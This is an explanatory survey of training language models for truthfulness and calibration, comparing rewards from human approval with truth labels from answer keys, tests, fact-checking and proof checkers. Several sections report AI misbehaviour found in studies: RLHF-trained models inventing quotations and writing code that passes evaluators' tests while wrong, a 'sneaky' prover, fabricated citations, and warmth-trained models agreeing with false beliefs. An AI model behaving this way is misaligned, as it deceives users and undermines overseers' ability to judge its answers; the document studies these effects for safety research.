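# Training language models to be truthful and calibrated from truth labels instead of human judgement

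## What truthfulness, calibration and truth labels are

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text will continue. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully, and much of this training relies on people who read the model's answers and mark the ones they think are right or better. These marks reward answers for convincing the reader, whether or not they are true. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One trains the model on truth labels, which are marks of right or wrong that do not depend on how convincing the model's text is. The other keeps the human judgements but treats them as fallible evidence, using a probability model of how often people approve true answers and false ones. Researchers hope that both methods will produce a model that states truths with well-founded confidence, including on subjects its overseers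 do not understand.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes a case in which a model's wrong answer became more convincing after RLHF, the usual name for training on human approval. Raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots. Before RLHF, the model chose the alien race and claimed that the text clearly rules out robots, but a rater noticed that the passage it quoted did not support this. After RLHF, the model again chose the alien race, wrote that the text clearly establishes the Belphins as one, and backed the choice with quotations from the story. The rater who judged this answer agreed with it, writing that the model "provides the evidence needed".

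If a developer trained the model on those two verdicts, the well-argued falsehood would earn a reward and the badly argued one would not, so the model would learn to pick better quotations and keep its wrong conclusion. A truth label would give both answers zero and reward only "robots". People produced this label too, as three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct choice for each question. It still counts as a truth label because the model's argument had no part in their decision.

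### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. It calls a system truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. Since almost everyone who says much is sometimes wrong, it also counts systems that rarely state falsehoods as truthful. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. *Truthful and honest AI*, a companion research agenda by Evans, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. This system is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round because that answer does better on science quizzes.

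What "belief" means for a program is debatable. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated a model as believing whatever it answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. They then gave the model a reason to lie and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60).

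That finding matters for truth labels because they record whether a statement is true, not whether the system believes it. A false statement therefore gets the same label whether it is a lie or an honest mistake. Evans and colleagues still preferred truthfulness as the target, because outsiders can check a statement without knowing what the system believes. A rule requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole, since a system that gains from a falsehood could obey the rule by coming to believe it.

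A model can avoid stating falsehoods by saying nothing, answering vaguely or replying "I don't know". On *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, a model that always replies "No comment" gets a perfect score for truthfulness, so Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) also scored informativeness. Their human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers both true and informative to 87%. The best model they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 58% and 21%, so well over half of its true answers were uninformative. Anyone who trains a model to avoid falsehoods has to decide how heavily to penalize abstention, or the model may learn to abstain too often.

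### What each kind of training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next word or word fragment, so it scores well by matching what people write, true or not. Lin and colleagues called the false statements that result "imitative falsehoods". In their test, the largest GPT-3 model output the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Larger models generally did worse on the test in 2021. Still larger models have since reversed that trend, as Ren and colleagues note, but the pretraining objective has no term for truth.

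Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. The model still learns to reproduce each example word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, receives a score for the whole answer, and shifts towards answers that score well. What it learns therefore depends on where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. Lambert regards RLHF as largely a way to shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

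Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a final number with a known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and gave the model a fixed reward if its answer passed the check and nothing if it failed. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR "the dominant paradigm" for the later training of reasoning models. Training on truth labels is therefore ordinary practice wherever a program can check the answers. However, the most common algorithm compares several answers to the same question with one another, so the model learns nothing from a question when all of its answers are wrong.

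Wen and colleagues separated three quantities that discussions of RLHF easily run together, and their programming task makes the differences concrete:

- **Correctness** is what the developer wants. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.
- **Human approval** is what a person concludes after looking. Students had ten minutes per program and could run tests of their own.
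- **The learned imitation of approval** is what the training optimises, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. It is normally a reward model. For programs the researchers had too few human verdicts to train one, so they built a stand-in. Having seen that their raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

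RLHF acts directly only on a model's imitation of correctness. Wen and colleagues found that as this imitation improves, human approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Truthfulness concerns what a model asserts, but a reader who cannot check an answer also needs to know how confident the model is. The probabilities a model assigns to words are a poor guide to its confidence. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why with the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that has to guess the next toss does best by always guessing heads, so it should give the word "heads" a probability near 100%. Preference training pushes in the same direction, towards whichever response earns the highest reward. One can instead ask the model to state its estimate of the chance, and most work on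 calibrated confidence concerns such stated probabilities.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its frequency of being right: of the answers it gives at 70%, 70% are right. Researchers commonly use three measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

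$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the AUROC as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half.

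Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence with 7 right and ten at 60% with 6 right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and by zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared errors add up to 2.5 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, and dividing the total of 4.9 by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.245. Pairing each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones gives 91 pairs for the AUROC. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and ties in 45, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 50.5/91, or about 0.55. The table compares this model with three others that also get 13 of 20 right.

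| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers (7 right), 60% on ten (6 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% on all twenty | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% on ten answers (7 right), 60% on ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 20% on every right answer, 10% on every wrong one | 0.555 | 0.4195 | 1 |

The model that gives 65% confidence every time has perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the overconfident one, but its confidence doesn't indicate which seven answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case and therefore reports all three measures together. The bottom row shows the opposite failure. The confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would reject every answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*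 (2026) points out, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score penalizes both faults. It splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, according to *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026). In the example, replacing 90% with 70% removes the calibration part, 0.02, and leaves 0.225. The remaining 0.225 can shrink only if the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score is also one of a family of scoring rules that reward a model for reporting its true probability, so it is useful in training as well as testing.

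Good calibration does not prove honesty either. In later work on teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, Lin, Hilton and Evans observed that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

### The 2021 programme and the two proposals

Much of this vocabulary dates from autumn 2021, when *TruthfulQA* and *Truthful AI* appeared within weeks of each other. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could have recognised this. They suggested training on curated and annotated texts, and reinforcement learning with feedback from people who check claims carefully. Evans's agenda added fine-tuning for calibrated uncertainty, which was "relatively unexplored" for language models at the time. Hilton, who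 co-wrote *TruthfulQA*, expected in his follow-up, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, that optimising human judgements would go a long way in the short term. But he already saw signs of that objective breaking down in WebGPT, an early OpenAI attempt at a truthful model.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged an underlying difficulty, which is that their training methods "depend on humans as the source of ground truth". They compared human overseers, as they will eventually be placed, to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Being more careful would not help a rater much in that position.

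Truth labels would avoid the difficulty only if they came from something other than a person's understanding of the answer, such as a proof checker or the later outcome of a predicted event. The labels in the Belphin example don't meet this condition because they come from readers who understood the story, even though those readers weren't rushed or influenced by the model's argument. Labels that don't depend on human understanding exist for only some questions, so training on them would also have to improve the model's answers to all the other questions, which nobody can mark.

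The other proposal, an evaluator model, starts from people's verdicts. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and approve 65% of what a model writes. If $x$ is the share that is right, then $0.9x + 0.4(1 - x) = 0.65$, so $x$ is one half. The approval rate therefore overstates the model's accuracy by 15 points. Correcting it does not require better raters, but it does require knowing their error rates, and it is impossible if they approve right and wrong answers equally often. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this reasoning to evaluation, using people's labels to calibrate a language model that acts as judge. Its correction assumes that the person and the judge err independently, given whether the answer is true. A falsehood persuasive enough to fool both would break that assumption. The paper also states that the human labels must be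 reliable or independently calibrated. If the raters do not understand the subject, someone would have to measure how often they are fooled without relying on their judgement.

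## Training on human approval compared with training on correctness

Wen and colleagues found that people approve a model's wrong answers more often after it has been trained on human approval. They also trained the same starting models on correctness and showed those outputs to people, so their experiment compares the two training signals directly.

### The design

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic exercises from a collection called APPS. The researchers started with two small models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, which they first fine-tuned on examples of each task.

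Three different rewards stood in for human approval:

- **A task-specific reward model for reading**, trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers to such questions. The people who gave these verdicts had no time limit.
- **A general reward model for reading**, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.
- **The two simplest tests for each program.** This reward correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, almost as well as a second person's verdict did (0.63) and better than the full set of tests (0.49).

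The researchers then sampled 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only a rating above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as disapproval.

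### Approval rose and correctness barely moved

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong in more than half of their judgements overall.

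Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had two options, so the model defended the same wrong answer both times. The rise of about 24 points came from more convincing arguments for those answers. An evaluator model fitted to verdicts from before training would therefore overestimate the trained model's accuracy.

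Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Evaluators also did not make less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

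### How the outputs misled people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their logical gaps were harder to spot.

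In programming, the trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although it had no access to those tests. Before training, its incorrect programs typically failed the first test. The programs written after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on testing. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators found the faulty function because the code was clearly structured. The program from after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluators' tests.

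If people cannot spot such errors from the text, a developer might try to detect them inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had built one from the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI. Their probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears. Wen and colleagues adapted the method and tuned it extensively. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

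They concluded that detectors validated on deliberately planted deception may miss deception that arises unintentionally. However, the test does not rule out a trace of the error in the model's activations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets such a result as a probe failing to transfer from one task to another.

### Rewarding correctness instead

In the second arm, reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues based the reward on truth labels instead of imitated human approval. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every official test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under approval training.

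This result supports truth labels, but part of the improvement in the reading task came from the model's weak explanations. The reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did not reward better explanations. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. This reduced false approvals without helping people recognise the right answers. In programming, where the tests evaluated the whole output, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Even here, Wen and colleagues caution against reading the stated confidences as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

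A truth label improves only the part of the output that it marks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, found this problem in school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded GPT-4-family models only for correct final answers, accuracy rose, but the written solutions became very different from human ones and hard for people with limited time to judge.

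They addressed this by rewarding solutions for being easy to check as well as correct. They repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions, and more if the verifier rated them likely to be correct. The "sneaky" prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions, with the same bonus for a high verifier rating. Training on these incorrect solutions was meant to help the verifier catch subtle errors.

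As training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". To avoid this shortfall, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it can be checked. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

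Both of these methods make correct answers easier to recognise, but they still need truth labels. The sneaky prover shows that if nobody knew the right answers, training a model on the verifier's approval could teach it to lie persuasively.

### The objection that the reward model lacked the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the approval arm and found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not check the answer. The model in training received a version of the story so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It could do little better than guess, so the only way left to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.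 In their reproduction of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Training on imitated approval now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% according to their main text, or from 36% to 70% according to their appendix. When they kept the new model and prompts but again removed most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell during training as it had in the original setup.

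Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since a person in a hurry cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned these limits and presented the setup as standard practice. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment exaggerates the effect.

Their criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size. But the flawed setup resembles the case that matters most for truth labels, where whoever gives the reward cannot tell whether the answer is right. The experiment suggests that training on approval rewards persuasion in that case. The repaired version suggests that it can reward accuracy when the judge has the evidence.

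Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were. Even as a model's accuracy improves to 72%, people could approve more of its remaining wrong answers.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the two tests checked part of what a correct program must do. However, the length limit cut off roughly a third of the descriptions, and a cap of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. The weakness of this result is that the reward was only a proxy for human verdicts.

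People without time pressure supplied the truth labels for both tasks, so the tasks show how haste affects judgement when a more careful person could find the truth. Neither task tests questions that none of the people involved understand. Wen and colleagues also note that they did not study more or less capable evaluators.

### Evidence from fabricated citations

In a pre-registered study published in November 2026, Naboulsi looked for similar behaviour in more recent open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. He asked 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine, and compared versions of the same models from before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of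 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the cited works exist. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who didn't check the citations would therefore reward adding more of them, real or not.

However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, because a model that has learned to supply sources on request may do so whether or not it can produce real ones. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so he could not establish that it caused the fabrication.

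### Training for warmth

People also like answers for qualities that have little to do with persuasion, such as friendliness. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a friendlier style affects accuracy. According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations (3,667 message pairs) to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

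The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual knowledge. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on *TruthfulQA*, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agreed.

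Ibrahim and colleagues tried to isolate the cause. When they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. Shorter answers explained little of the difference in error rates between the warm models and the originals.

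The experiment shows that training a model for a quality people like can lower its accuracy, even when the developer doesn't intend to change the content, and that standard tests may not reveal the drop. It doesn't show that RLHF has this effect, because the models only imitated rewritten examples, without any reward or human approval.

### What approval training does to confidence

Approval training can also damage calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites work from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's, showing that RLHF can make a model concentrate its probability on too few answers. It also compares Llama 2 with the RLHF-trained chat version and reports that the chat model's answers depended more on how a question was phrased. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a general pattern in which base models, which have had only pretraining, are reasonably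 calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy.

Overconfidence comes partly from the reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct, so the model being trained learns to sound confident. The chat format also contributes, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

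Recent work attributes much of the loss of calibration to reward optimisation rather than to post-training in general. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a finding by Xie and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence, while common methods of optimising rewards or preferences (PPO, GRPO and DPO) produce overconfidence. The loss may be reversible. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a result that further supervised fine-tuning restores calibration. Replacing approval with correctness is not enough by itself, because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also increases overconfidence.

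The problem persists in newer models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on four sets of questions with fixed answer options. Even in its least confident group of answers, the model's average confidence was 79% to 94%, depending on the set, but only 41% to 55% of those answers were right.

Asking a model to state its confidence helps somewhat. Research from 2023 found that the confidence instruction-tuned models state is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their words, though later work still found it too high. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on the narrow task of identifying which answer came from a teenager. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

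## Where truth labels come from and how they go wrong

In most datasets that developers call "ground truth", as in the labels Wen and colleagues used, a careful person worked out the answer before the model wrote anything. Such a label is only as good as that person's understanding. The table sorts the main sources of labels by the point at which human understanding enters.

| Source of the label | Where human understanding enters | What someone had to understand |
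|---|---|---|
| Experts with ample time | At the label | The answer |
| Answer keys | At the label | The solution to each problem |
| Fact-checking against reference texts | At the label, through the text | The subject, when writing the reference |
| Program tests | At the question, and at the label if a person works out the expected outputs | What the program should do |
| Proof checkers | At the question | The theorem's statement, but not its proof |
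| Later events | At the question | What would count as the event happening |
| Problems that a program both generates and solves | Nowhere for the individual problem | Only how the generating program works |
| A model's agreement with itself | Nowhere | Nothing, but nothing ties the mark to the truth either |

### Answer keys

An answer key pairs each question with a reference answer. The verifier extracts the final answer from the model's response, standardises its format and returns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Each check takes almost no compute, but someone had to solve each problem to write the key.

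Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors made by verifiers, the programs that check answers, and found that verifiers mostly fail by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they accept only 86–93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of right answers. Differences in notation cause many of these errors. For example, a program that compares characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Verifiers accept wrong answers less often, but one accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

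The answer key may also be incomplete. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) sampled 20 mathematics answers from a set that earlier researchers had collected as supposedly wrong, and found that 8 were right. For some problems, the key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had one language model list every valid answer and another look for matches, checked samples of the results by hand, and removed 16.4% of the set.

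### Program tests

A test suite runs the model's program on chosen inputs and passes it only if every output matches the expected one. Whoever writes the tests has to know what the program should do but doesn't have to read its code, so tests can grade code that no person has understood. Running the tests takes little effort, and most of the work is writing enough of them.

Tests tend to accept wrong programs because they cover only the inputs that someone thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests eighty-fold for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Having language models write the tests introduced the opposite error. In one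 study, 61.9% of the tests they wrote for repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair.

### Claim-by-claim fact-checking

A biography or a medical explanation usually mixes true statements with false ones, so a single mark for the whole text says little. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used a method called FactScore to mark the statements separately:

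1. A language model splits the text into "atomic" claims, each stating one fact.
2. A second, smaller model compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article and decides whether the article supports it.
3. The text's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.

In one example, a model described Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. He is a cellist born in 1955, so Wikipedia supports only one of the sentence's three claims, his birthplace, and the sentence scores one third.

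Automating fact-checking saves a lot of time and money. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional fact-checkers took about 9 minutes per biography and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $4 each. At those rates, checking the 3,550 biographies they generated for their own experiment would have taken over 500 hours and cost about $14,000.

According to Tian and colleagues, scores of this kind agree closely with people's judgements of factuality. However, a FactScore label depends on what Wikipedia's editors wrote. The method therefore rewards a model for repeating an article's mistakes, and it counts true facts that the article omits as unsupported. Niche subjects may not have a good article.

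A language model used as a verifier can also misjudge a claim. Gupta and Joshi report that on competition mathematics, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Verifiers do worse without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite one that had no reference and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, which suggests that such verifiers would be poor at overseeing capable models.

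Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without reference texts. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. This measures how consistent the model's answers are and requires no human judgement. But a misconception that the model repeats all 20 times gets a perfect score, so the score isn't a truth label.

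### Experts with ample time

The obvious way to fix a bad label is to have someone competent check it again. Zhu and Kang did this for 600 random items from BIRD, a collection of English questions paired with database queries that are supposed to answer them. For each item, one researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. They corrected 372 of the 600 items, or 62%.

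People also wrote the original queries, so human labels can be wrong even when no model tried to persuade the labeler. Across five base models, training on the original items gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. But rechecking labels works only where somebody can tell what the right answer is. In this case, the researchers had to understand both the question and the database. The second researcher also saw the first's proposal, so a misreading they shared would have gone unnoticed.

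In research mathematics, checking a proof by hand can mean redoing the work. After Levent Alpöge publicised a proof in 2026, the mathematician Phillip Engel told Quanta Magazine that he had done all the computations he needed to convince himself it was true. Other experts said a consensus would take some time.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker removes most of that work. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker in recent AI mathematics, a theorem and its proof are both written as computer code. The checker accepts the proof if every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms, and rejects it otherwise. No person needs to be able to follow the argument.

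The exponent of matrix multiplication shows how far this goes. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about $n^{2.81}$. If $C(n)$ is the smallest number of arithmetic operations that suffices, the exponent is the lowest power of $n$ that algorithms can approach:

$$\omega = \inf\{\tau : C(n) = O(n^{\tau})\}$$

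Many researchers expected the answer to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, 111 pages long, that it is 9/4, together with a version in Lean. The file containing the formal statement is short and readable, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains. A reader who wants to know what Lean has established needs to understand four things:

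- An algorithm is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from the matrix entries and constants.
- Each operation costs one unit.
- The outputs must equal the matrix product exactly, as polynomials, and not just for some test matrices.
- The exponent is the limit on growth rates given above, and the theorem states that it equals 9/4 over every field (every number system with the usual four operations).

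Someone who knows the subject can judge whether these definitions express the usual question. The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists, uses it to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, and reaches a contradiction because such networks cannot become that small. Nobody has to follow this argument to trust the result, because programs can check it. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and left no step unproved.

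The computation required is modest. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that an average result in its October release took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking another large Lean proof, in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026), took 11.1 hours on one core of an Apple M2 Pro. For an earlier OpenAI release, a person checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

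People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For instance, OpenAI's paper allows algorithms to divide, whereas the Lean version does not. Maier considers this harmless for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions over infinite fields. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. The Lean check covers nothing in the paper beyond the formal statement. This matters in practice, since OpenAI had to withdraw three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

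Mistranslation is a bigger problem when developers need thousands of formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings. These findings included statements so empty that they were trivial to prove and others that were impossible to prove. If a model proves an empty statement, the checker will correctly accept the proof, but the label will be worthless.

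A correct label also does not explain the result, so outside researchers have had to work to understand it. After OpenAI published the faster algorithm in October, Rafael Pass found a constructive proof of his own, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In December, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that one section of the November paper has a further consequence. It implies that ordinary logic circuits that look for duplicates in a list must grow faster than the list does, which they described as a long-standing barrier. The Lean proof covered only the special networks, so Go Check Yourself wrote the missing step. Lean's acceptance of the original proof had not revealed this consequence.

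Proof checkers are the best source of truth labels on matters that overseers do not understand, but they cover the narrowest range of questions, because most of what people ask a language model cannot be stated in a formal language like Lean.

### Random and systematic errors

All of these sources produce some wrong labels, but how much damage the errors do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Suppose a verifier rewards 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general, with a false positive rate $\rho^{+}$ and a false negative rate $\rho^{-}$, it is

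$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

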